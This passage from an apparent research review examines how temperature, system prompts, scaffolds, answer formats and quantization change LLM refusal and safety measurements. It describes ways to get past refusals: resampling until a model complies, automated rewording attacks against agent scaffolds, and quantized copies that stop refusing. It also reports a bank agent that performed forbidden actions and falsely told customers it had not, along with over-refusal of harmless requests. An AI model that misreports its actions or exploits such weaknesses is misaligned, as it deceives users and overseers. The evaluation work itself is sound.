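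Larsen's stability index is the share of a request's 20 replies that have the most common label. For instance, a request for copyrighted text got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones, so its index was 11/20, or 0.55. A request "flips" if its replies do not all get the same label. The table gives the percentage of requests that flipped across the five seeds at each temperature, and across all 20 replies.

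| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

Replies can differ even at temperature 0, where they should be identical, because tiny rounding differences on the graphics processor can change which token scores highest. At this setting, Llama 3.1 gave five identical replies to 73% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 to only 18%. The judge was also inconsistent, giving mixed labels to 9 of the 154 requests for which Qwen 2.5's five replies were identical. At least 9 of that model's 81 flips at temperature 0 therefore came from the judge alone.

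Many flips are also fairly mild. On average across the four models, 24.9% of requests flipped, but the figure drops to 11.4% if partial answers count as refusals. Copyright requests were by far the least stable group. The index was below 0.8 for 89% of them, but for none of the 15 requests about self-harm. A developer worried about weapons therefore can't assume that its model's answers on that topic vary as much as its answers to requests for song lyrics.

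For Llama 3.1, Larsen calculated that for 7.5% of requests, the label of a single reply would differ from the most common label among all 20 replies. When the temperature was fixed and single replies were compared with the most common label among five, the rate was 1.3% at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1. This rate is a good measure of whether two testers would agree, but a poor measure of danger. If a model complies with a request 8 times in 20 and refuses 12 times, the majority label is "refuse", and a tester whose single reply shows compliance is counted as mistaken.

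Compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, even though labels were generally less stable there. Larsen suggests that hotter sampling may produce muddled text that doesn't answer the request. This does happen at higher temperatures. In a pilot for another experiment, *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that 70.5% of Llama 3.1's replies were degenerate at temperature 1.5 with a top-p of 0.9, and nearly all of them were at temperature 2. The table with the invented odds illustrates another possible reason. If most of the compliance comes from requests that the model usually answers, a higher temperature lowers the rate by making it refuse some of them. The copyright requests, which drew full compliance 46% of the time, probably include many of that kind. Under either explanation, the lower rate is not evidence that the model has become more careful.

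Larsen also estimated how many attempts an attacker would need to get a compliant reply. Among the 454 pairings of a request and a model with at least one compliant reply, the median expected number was two. This excludes pairings that produced no compliance in 20 replies, which are not necessarily safe. A pairing with a 14% chance of compliance on each reply would still produce none in 20 replies about 5% of the time.

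### Newer and hosted models

Zhang and colleagues studied 16 models that companies run on their own servers, including versions of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4. They sent 315 harmful requests in ten languages and drew ten replies to each request at each of up to four settings, with temperatures from 0.4 to 1.3. A model's average failure rate hardly depended on the setting. Its highest and lowest rates differed by 0.26 to 2.51 percentage points, while rates across all models and settings ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%. A company choosing among these models could have tested them at almost any of the four settings and made much the same choice.

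Agreement between settings was lower on which requests were unsafe. Zhang and colleagues measured it with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from 0.48 to 0.76 across the models. The median was 0.66 between the two lowest-temperature settings and 0.55 between the highest and the second lowest, so most of the disagreement was present even between settings with similar temperatures. Temperature is therefore probably not the main reason, and much of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between one sample and the next.

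Zhang and colleagues write that higher temperatures were consistently less safe within each model family, but their results are more mixed. The safest Claude configuration was Claude 3 Haiku at temperature 1, the highest temperature they tried on that model.

The effect of temperature also seems to differ between model families. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) compared temperatures 0 and 0.7 on 440 unsafe instructions. The higher temperature raised the average failure rate of models based on Llama 3.2 1B but had no visible effect on those based on Mistral 7B. Nearly all the models were copies the team had fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds. The results for different copies overlapped enough that a team with only one Llama copy might have reached the opposite conclusion. I would not infer from this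 that Mistral models in general are insensitive to temperature.

 That leaves the Llama result as weak evidence of an effect and the Mistral result as weak evidence against one.

Howard and colleagues tested more recent open models, including Qwen 3.8 and three sizes of Gemma 4. For each prompt that a model refused at temperature 0, they drew ten replies at higher temperatures. At temperature 2, between 84% and 98% of individual replies were still refusals, depending on the model and the prompt collection. But between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten draws.

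Temperature 2 is unusual, but Google recommends temperature 1 for Gemma 4, and the experiment also used the recommended top-p and top-k. At those recommended settings, with step-by-step reasoning off and ten draws per prompt, the 12B version gave at least one non-refusal on 6.8% of the prompts it had refused at temperature 0. For the smaller E4B version, the figure was 16.9%.

These results also show that p varies widely between prompts. At temperature 1, Qwen 3.8 lost about 5% of its refusals in a single draw. If every prompt had a 5% chance of failing on each draw, about 40% would have failed at least once in ten draws, but only 14% did. Incoherent replies may explain part of the gap, since they count as lost refusals but not as non-refusals. Even so, most of the failures probably came from a minority of prompts.

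The design makes higher temperatures look somewhat worse than they are. It includes only prompts that the model refused at temperature 0, so it counts lost refusals but misses prompts that the model answered at 0 and refused at 2. Some of the refused prompts were also harmless, and answering those is an improvement.

### Ten thousand replies to one question

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five open models, drew 10,000 replies to each at temperature 1, and compared the results with a single reply at temperature 0.

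| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one draw at T = 0 | Requests with at least one, 10,000 draws at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The two columns differ in both temperature and number of draws, but repetition accounts for most of the change, because the share of requests with a harmful reply kept rising as Angell and colleagues drew more replies at temperature 1. The ranking also changed, with Llama 3.1 8B doing better than Qwen 2.5 7B when they drew few replies and worse after about 1,000.

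With this many draws, a judge that wrongly labels just one safe reply in 10,000 as harmful will make 63% of safe requests appear to fail. Olmo's result is somewhat reassuring, because if the judge had mislabeled more than about one in 50,000 of Olmo's replies, those errors alone would have produced a figure above 17.9%. But Chouldechova and colleagues warn that judges can make more mistakes on one model's replies than on another's, so the figure for Llama could still include many false alarms.

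Drawing 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of draws. They use a steering vector to make an unsafe version of the model, draw replies from that version, and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose the unsafe version gives 100 harmful replies in 500 draws, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to produce each of them. The estimated rate of harmful replies for the original model is then 100 ÷ 2,000 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. In their tests, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer draws.

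If each request has a one in 10,000 chance of getting an unsafe reply, one person would need about 6,900 attempts to have an even chance of getting one, but 10,000 people asking once each will get one on average. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore try to predict from a small test what will happen in a full-scale deployment. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, then extrapolate from how the highest probability grows as they add queries. Their forecasts held for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

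People who try again tend to change their wording, which the formula does not account for. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewrites of a request could change the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. Fifty rewordings may therefore succeed where 50 identical requests would fail. When a user argues with the model in the same conversation, the attempts are not independent, because the model's earlier refusal is part of the input for its next reply.

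### When the host fixes the temperature

Some hosted reasoning models no longer let users set the temperature. If a host runs every request at one temperature, the developer can test at that temperature, and nobody has to extrapolate the results to another. This makes estimates of the average failure rate more reliable, at least until the host changes the setting.

Fixing the temperature does not stop people from asking again. Angell and colleagues kept it at 1 for all 10,000 draws, and Llama 3.1 still eventually gave a harmful reply to most requests. A host could fix the temperature at 0 instead, which would make repeated attempts much less useful, but Larsen's results suggest that replies would still vary somewhat.

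A host that controls the software has better defences. It can limit the number of attempts or watch for accounts that keep sending the same dangerous request. It can also use a method proposed by Howard and colleagues, in which the software first runs the model at temperature 0 for a few tokens. If the reply begins like a refusal, the software completes and returns it. Otherwise, it starts again at the higher temperature. At temperature 2, between 14.5% and 38.2% of refused prompts produced at least one non-refusal in ten draws without this method, compared with between 1.5% and 11.9% with it. The method added only 2% to 4% to the typical response time for other prompts. It cannot help with a prompt that the model already answers at temperature 0.

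None of these restrictions apply to someone who downloads the weights. That person can sample replies to the same question for hours on a home computer, at any temperature, without anyone counting them.

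## System prompts, agent scaffolds and answer formats

Someone who runs a downloaded model can change its system prompt as easily as its temperature, but the effect is harder to predict. Temperature only changes how the software draws from the model's scores, so a tester who knows the odds of a refusal at one temperature can calculate them at any other. A system prompt is part of the model's input, so changing it changes the scores themselves. The tester can't calculate the new odds and has to run the model again to measure them.

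Developers, operators, packagers and users can all write system prompts, and a single employee can change one. In February 2025, users noticed that the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to an xAI engineer quoted in Fortune (2025), one employee had added the line, and the company removed it after people complained. Users could see the line because xAI lets them read Grok's prompts, but outsiders can't check a prompt that an operator keeps private.

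### Experiments that change only the system prompt

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, studied requests for help with protein design. In a side experiment, they sent 36 requests to five models under four system prompts. They sampled five replies for each combination at temperature 0.7, for a total of 3,600. A third of the requests concerned harmless human proteins, a third dangerous pathogens, and a third toxins or other tightly controlled agents, so refusing was often the wrong response. The table gives the percentage of replies that were refusals.

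| Model | No system prompt | Told to use professional judgement about risks | Told the user is an approved researcher | Told to refuse when in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.4 | 97.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 | 87.2 | 80.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.0 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 31.1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35.6 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 86.7 |

None of Nova Pro's 540 replies under the first three system prompts was a refusal, so a tester who tried only those prompts could easily have concluded that the system prompt made no difference. Under the last prompt, Nova Pro moved from joint last to second place, ahead of Claude Sonnet.

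The results for the two Claude models hardly changed, but most of their refusals came from a filter in Anthropic's service rather than from the models. This stability is therefore evidence about the service, and it may not hold where the filter is absent.

Nova Pro's 86.7% refusal rate also includes many mistaken refusals. Even if it refused every request about pathogens and toxins, it must have refused at least 60% of the harmless ones to reach that rate. The instruction made it refuse more, but the overall rate doesn't show whether it got better at recognising dangerous requests.

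Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these two effects with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then

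d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A higher d′ means the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones more sharply. A lower c means it refuses more of both.

One study ran 13 models under each of 72 system prompts that set different priorities, such as answering directly or refusing unsafe requests. The average response criterion (c) was 0.553 under prompts that favoured answering and 0.302 under those that favoured refusing, and all 13 models had a lower c under the prompts that favoured refusing. Changes in sensitivity (d′) were smaller and less consistent. Making the prompts more specific, with explicit rules and a default for unclear cases, also lowered c without reliably raising d′.

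For a model with a d′ of 2.4, about the average, those two values of c imply the following refusal rates.

| Prompt favours | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | 74% | 4% |
| Refusing | 82% | 7% |

A developer that tested only unsafe requests would see the share the model failed to refuse drop from 26% to 18%, and might conclude that the new prompt had improved the model's judgement. Some of those non-refusals would be harmless, because Gupta and Tanwisuth counted a clarifying question or a safe alternative as a non-refusal.

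If d′ is fairly stable, an operator could use it to estimate how often its model refuses unsafe requests under its own prompt. Suppose the model refuses 5% of harmless requests that look risky. It would then refuse 79% of unsafe requests at a d′ of 2.46, the average under prompts that favoured answering, and 73% at 2.25, the average under prompts that asked for evidence. These estimates are useful but rough, because individual models may vary more than the average and the formula assumes bell curves of equal width. The evidence on the newest models is also thin. Ten open models received 850 requests under each prompt, while GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received 28 to 30.

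An operator who checks only that its product still answers permitted questions may not notice that a new prompt has changed what the product refuses. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tests whether chatbots built for one job turn down requests outside it. In one experiment, the researchers lengthened the system prompt paragraph by paragraph. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on permitted questions stayed between 96% and 99%, but refusal rates for off-topic requests changed much more across the models. Qwen 3 30B's refusal rate for disguised off-topic requests rose from 2.5% to 23.5%.

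### Sixteen hours of Grok

In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised, blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, and called the problem "independent of the underlying language model" (KOST 103.5, *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*, 2025). The company said the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and restored outdated instructions (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). One of them led Grok to copy the tone of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*). The update stayed active for 16 hours.

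If xAI's account is right, a safety test of Grok on 6 July would have covered a configuration that was replaced the following night, although the weights did not change. xAI had a reason to prefer this explanation, since a bad instruction is easier to fix than a bad model. The claim that the problem was independent of the model also goes too far. The instructions may have triggered the posts, but another model might have refused to imitate extremists, just as the models in *RefusalBench* responded very differently to the same sentence. Testing this would require running the old instructions on several models.

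### The same questions through three scaffolds

A scaffold usually adds its own instructions, and some scaffolds also rewrite the user's question. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras of Harvard sent the same questions to six models both directly and through three scaffolds. The models were the February 2026 versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2.

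The simplest scaffold, ReAct, lets the model alternate between reasoning and using tools, here a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt. In the critic scaffold, a second call to the same model checks the draft answer for problems such as bias, and the model may then revise it once. Map-reduce splits the question into sub-questions, answers them in separate calls to the model (the workers), and combines the results in a final call.

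Gringras used four benchmarks, each with its own definition of a safe answer.

| Benchmark | Items | Safe answer | Safe when asked directly | Change under map-reduce (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 800 | The one the passage supports, which is often "can't be determined" | 90.8% | About −8 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | The truth instead of a common misconception | 83.5% | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 500 | Help with 375 harmless requests, refusal of 125 unsafe ones | 74.5% | +8.4 |
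| Sycophancy | 500 | The option that does not flatter the user's opinion | 33.8% | +0.4 |

After exclusions, the study had 60,112 scored replies. Of the replies to direct calls, 75.9% were safe, compared with 75.1% under ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% under map-reduce. Before collecting data, Gringras registered a margin of 2 percentage points within which a scaffold would count as equivalent to direct calls. ReAct and the critic stayed within that margin. Map-reduce lowered measured safety by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

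Most of these items have little to do with dangerous requests. On the 125 that do, the share Llama 4 failed to refuse tripled under map-reduce, from 5.6% to 16.8%. The average score on that benchmark still rose across the six models, because they refused far fewer of the harmless requests, which make up three-quarters of the list. A developer worried about weapons would want separate scores for dangerous and harmless requests.

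### How the answer options got lost

Most of the benchmark questions were multiple-choice, but the workers in the map-reduce scaffold hardly ever received the answer options. Suppose a passage mentions a grandfather and his grandson in a phone shop but doesn't say which of them struggled with the app. The question is who did, and the options are the grandfather, the grandson and "can't be determined". A worker might receive only the sub-question "Who is likely to find the app difficult?" and answer that older people often do. The model making the final call receives the original question and all three options, but also the worker's answer, and may choose the grandfather.

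On ambiguous BBQ questions, DeepSeek's rate of biased choices rose from 2.7% under direct calls to 28.9% under map-reduce. Gringras traced a sample of runs to see which calls included the answer options. The options appeared in 75 of the 150 calls that split up a question, but in only 8 of the 423 calls to workers.

Gringras then put the options back into every worker's prompt and reran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions on five models.

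| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Opus recovered almost everything it had lost, while Llama 4 recovered nothing. The new prompt also included an instruction for the workers to consider the options, which may account for some of the gain. Still, the missing options probably explain much of the loss in four of the five models.

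The wording of a scaffold's instructions can matter more than how many calls it makes. Gringras compared chains of four calls that differed only in how insistently they told the model to look for bias. The mildest version changed each model's BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points. The most insistent version lowered it in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral, largely because models began to answer "can't be determined" when the passage did contain the answer. A matching instruction to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores in all six. A scaffold is therefore partly a set of system prompts, and knowing only that a product "uses a critic" is not enough to predict the critic's effect.

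### Multiple choice and free text

Removing the answer options can also raise a score if every call still receives the whole question. Gringras gave five of the models 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended versions.

| Items | Safe or correct, multiple-choice | Safe or correct, free text | Difference (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
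| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge, not safety) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The top-scoring model on the sycophancy items also differed between formats. GPT-5.2 led in multiple choice with 57.1%, while Opus led in free text with 75.0%, up from 42.1% in multiple choice. But each of these percentages is based on only 140 replies to 70 items. A program read the chosen letter in the multiple-choice version, while a language model judged the free-text answers, so the gap between formats combines any change in the models' behaviour with any difference in scoring strictness.

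Some evidence suggests that answer format also changes behaviour. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) examined WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and links requiring a letter answer to the suppression of refusals that open questions would normally trigger. A model could then answer dangerous questions in a multiple-choice test that it would refuse in a chat. Outside safety research, findings on format effects differ. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites one study in which models' preferences became stronger without fixed options and another in which the two formats gave fairly consistent results.

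### Did the behaviour change, or only the score?

When two tests disagree, a tester can score the same replies in a different way. Any difference in the results is a failure of measurement. The tester can also keep the scoring and change the configuration. If the scoring is equally accurate for both configurations, a difference shows that the model behaved differently, so the original result was sound but lacked external validity.

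*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gives a clear case of measurement failure. DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful replies ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across 12 versions of one judge model's instructions. Much of the variation came from rewordings that were supposed to mean the same thing.

A scoring fault can reverse the apparent effect of a system prompt. In the protein experiment, one judge gave the label "non-response" to 58% of the replies it scored, although many were long technical answers. When Weidener and colleagues counted non-responses as refusals, telling DeepSeek R1 to refuse when in doubt seemed to lower its refusal rate from 93.3% to 77.2%. When they left non-responses out, the same instruction raised the rate from 15.0% to 31.1%. The table above uses the corrected figures.

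Map-reduce produced failures of both kinds. Gringras counted a multiple-choice answer as unsafe if the scoring program could not read it, which happened to 5.7% of Opus's map-reduce answers. By this rule, Opus lost 14.7 points on the multiple-choice benchmarks under map-reduce. With the unreadable answers left out, it lost 10.7 points, which reflects a real change in what the system answered. That change would matter to a company that runs multiple-choice questions through such a scaffold. But people who chat with a product rarely supply answer options that the scaffold could drop, so the 7.3-point average is a poor estimate for them. Splitting their questions could still lose other information, such as a sentence that reveals a dangerous purpose.

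### Opposite effects on two models

On the sycophancy items, the average change under map-reduce was only 0.4 points, but some models changed a lot. The table shows how often each model gave an answer that did not flatter the user. Gemini is missing because the service had substituted an older version.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
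| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

An interaction here means that the scaffold's effect depends on the model. For Opus and Llama 4, its size is the difference between their changes, 18.8 − (−16.8), or 35.6 points. Adding the average change to Opus's direct score would predict 49.4% under map-reduce, which is 17 points too high. The same method would predict 11.4% for Llama 4, which is 18 points too low. A company choosing between the two would see Opus lead by 38 points in a direct test but by 2.4 points in a product that uses map-reduce.

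One possible reason is that the models' sub-questions sometimes mentioned the user's politics, values or stated opinions. Opus did this in 50% of its sets of sub-questions, and Llama 4 in 26%. When Opus did so, only 18.7% of its final answers went against the user's view, compared with 46.0% when it did not. This is only a correlation, since Gringras did not control which questions led to such mentions. Map-reduce may also have garbled the questions and pulled the models toward similar, middling scores. The range of their scores shrank from 38 points to 16.

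### How much do scaffolds matter?

Gringras calculated that the choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variance in the results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. The 0.5% figure is a poor guide to the size of the risk, because it already reflects a 7.3-point gap between the highest and lowest of the four average safety rates, 75.9% and 68.6%. A yes-or-no result that is safe 74% of the time has a variance of 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.19. The variance between the four average rates is about 0.0009, which is a little under 0.5% of 0.19.

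The problem is worse when failures are rare. If a scaffold tripled a model's failure rate from 1% to 3%, and a tester ran half the prompts with it and half without, the scaffold would again explain only about 0.5% of the variance. The share of variance also comes from averages over all the models, so opposite changes, such as those of Opus and Llama 4, cancel out.

The equivalence results for ReAct and the critic are better evidence that scaffolds can be harmless. But they are also averages, and only 4 of the 12 comparisons that each covered one scaffold on one benchmark passed the same equivalence test. ReAct also had little chance to make a difference, because it called the model again only after the model used a tool, which happened in about 24% of the runs with records. The other runs were close to direct calls with some extra instructions.

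Gringras ran every model at temperature 0 except GPT-5.2, which does not let users set it, so the results may differ at the temperatures people normally use. Gringras also built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and its prompts or answer-reading rules could have favoured Opus in ways that are hard to detect. The main finding holds without Opus, though the map-reduce loss falls from 7.3 points to 5.6. The study tested only simple scaffolds, without outside search or memory.

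Working products can change a model's behavior much more. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) put four GPT models into five existing scaffolds for scientific research and sent them 50 requests to make chemicals more harmful. They drew three replies to each request and counted the request as a failure if any reply was harmful. The table shows the change in failure rate, in percentage points, from the same model without the scaffold, for undisguised requests.

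| Scaffold | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

One request is worth 2 points, so the small changes are not evidence of an effect. GPT-5.2's rise from 2% to 72% in DrugAgent is far too large to be chance. GPT-6 Luna kept refusing in every scaffold, but newer models have not necessarily solved the problem. When Lee and colleagues used a program that keeps rewording a request in response to the model's replies, GPT-6 Luna's failure rate rose from 2% without a scaffold to between 8% and 30% with one. The researchers do not know which parts of the scaffolds were responsible.

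Scaffolds can have smaller effects when the rules are clear and the requests are ordinary. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) ran four open models as customer-service agents in a simulated bank, with five scaffolds and 156 cases. Averaged over the models, the share of cases handled correctly ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1% across the scaffolds. Gemma 4 31B, the model from the Background, stayed between 89.7% and 93.6%. A Qwen model was the worst of the four when it had to search for the bank's rules (82.1%) and the best when a second copy of itself reviewed each action (93.6%). The test for whether scaffolds affected the models differently fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), so this is weaker evidence of an interaction than Gringras's.

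Some failures did carry over between scaffolds. All five scaffolds handled only 67% to 71% of loan-withdrawal cases correctly, mostly because the models miscounted the days in the 14-day limit. If a model fails because it lacks an ability, a new scaffold that leaves the hard step to the model is unlikely to help. Huyut also found that in 26% of violations, the agent carried out a forbidden action and told the customer that it had not. Anyone who scored the conversation without checking the bank's records would have counted those cases as correct refusals.

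A developer that cannot test every configuration can reasonably expect little change from a scaffold that passes on the whole question and adds few instructions. It can save its tests for scaffolds that rewrite the question, add strong instructions or give the model tools. These tests can be small, since Lee and colleagues found the 70-point increase with 300 replies, half of them without the scaffold.

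## Quantized copies on local machines and third-party hosts

Quantization changes a model's weights, unlike system prompts and scaffolds, which change only its input. A 4-bit copy may therefore not refuse the same requests as the 16-bit original.

### Rounding to sixteen values

One simple method divides the weights into groups of 64. In each group, the software finds the smallest and largest weights, spaces sixteen allowed values evenly between them, and rounds each weight to the nearest one. If the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.45, the allowed values are 0.05 apart, so 0.12 becomes 0.10 and 0.13 becomes 0.15.

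A single large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. If the largest weight were 1.20 instead of 0.45, the allowed values would be 0.10 apart, and 0.12 and 0.13 would both become 0.10.

The file must also record where each group's values start and how far apart they are. These two numbers take 16 bits each, which adds half a bit per weight, so a "4-bit" copy actually uses 4.5 bits per weight. Kaya (2026) rounded small models this way in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, and the total error in a typical block of weights was about 9% of the size of the weights.

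People who run models at home mostly use GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp and Ollama. It comes in several types, such as Q8_0, Q4_K_M and Q2_K, where the number after the Q is the approximate number of bits per weight. Q4_K_M keeps some parts of the model at higher precision, and in Kaya's copies it averaged 5 bits per weight. This may be why Ollama's standard download of Gemma 4 31B is larger than Google's estimate for a 4-bit copy.

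AWQ and GPTQ are two other methods, common on servers with graphics processors. Both run a sample of text, called calibration data, through the model to determine how to round its weights. AWQ rescales parts of the model so that the most important weights lose less precision. GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the errors. The same method applied to the same model with different calibration data will produce different copies.

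### What packagers check

Anyone can make a 4-bit copy of a model with a single command, and Kaya notes that the person who does so is often a third party who checks only whether the copy is still capable. This is understandable, because people compress a model to get nearly the same usefulness from less memory. Automated capability tests are also easy to run, whereas a refusal test needs harmful prompts and a judge.

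Even the capability checks tend to be weak. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None had stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent. Singh also collected 1,707 comparisons from public test records. In 145 of them, the compressed model and the original had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

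Likewise, a quantized copy can have the same refusal rate as the original model while answering different dangerous requests. If it answers ten that the original refused and refuses ten that the original answered, the rate doesn't change.

### Fifty-one models and formats

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines whether a packager could use capability tests instead of safety tests. The study covered 51 combinations of model and format, built from six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Kadadekar compared each compressed copy with its 16-bit original, or with the most precise copy available. Kadadekar measured quality by comparing replies with reference answers and scoring the replies for coherence.

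In nine combinations, quality stayed within 2 percentage points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The 68-point drop occurred in a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B. A packager who checked only quality would have approved that copy, because its similarity to the reference answers rose by 8.5 points.

The table shows how many of these nine hidden failures occurred in each format. It also shows how many copies failed Kadadekar's full set of safety checks, and the largest change in refusal, up or down, as scored by a judge model.

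| Format | Copies | Hidden failures | Rejected | Largest change in judged refusal (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 3 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 4 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 5 | 51.4 |

The falls of 12 to 68 points come from a separate score, which Kadadekar calls direct refusal, so they can't be compared with the last column. The choice of score matters because a phrase-matching rule and the judge gave refusal rates 65 points apart for the Q4_K_M copy of Mistral 7B. But AWQ and GPTQ also did far worse than Q4_K_M on judged refusal. When a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 replies, none of the hidden failures disappeared.

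No quality measure could have served as a warning, because in each of Kadadekar's 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the two rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others. Examining the models' internal activity did not help much either. Researchers can often find a direction in that activity that is associated with refusing, but this direction was almost unchanged in every AWQ and GPTQ copy Kadadekar examined, including those that had stopped refusing.

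The text of the refusals was more informative. Copies that refused less tended to lose their stock opening phrases and begin refusals in more varied ways. A score based on such features flagged all nine hidden failures and one borderline case, but Kadadekar tuned it on the same copies, so it may do worse on new ones.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya found that rounding can also make a model refuse more, although Kadadekar's results might suggest that it reduces refusals. Kaya used three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and set out the main tests before collecting the data for them. The study also included an 8-bit copy of each model, which predicted text almost exactly as well as the original.

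Changed labels on these 8-bit copies were a poor guide to changes in the overall rate of harmful replies. In one test, the judge labeled the copy's reply differently from the original's on between 3% and 10% of prompts, but the rate of harmful replies moved by no more than 1.2 percentage points. Larsen found that sampling alone can also change labels, but Kaya used no random sampling. A tiny change in the weights had altered some borderline replies, turning harmful ones harmless about as often as the reverse.

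Kaya ran two main tests. In the first, Kaya supplied the beginning of a compliant reply and measured how often the model continued with harmful content. In the second, the model wrote the whole reply to each of 400 harmful requests disguised with tactics that real users have tried. The table shows the change in compliance rate, in percentage points, from the original model to the standard 4-bit copy.

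| Model | Opening supplied | Model writes the whole reply |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | +6.2 | −2.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0 | −10.3 |
| Qwen 3 4B | −1.6 | +3.8 |

Only the 6.2-point rise and the 10.3-point fall were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the second test, Llama's compliance fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. Its refusal rate for harmless requests written in the same disguised style also rose by 5.7 points, so the fall in compliance does not mean that it had become better at recognising harm.

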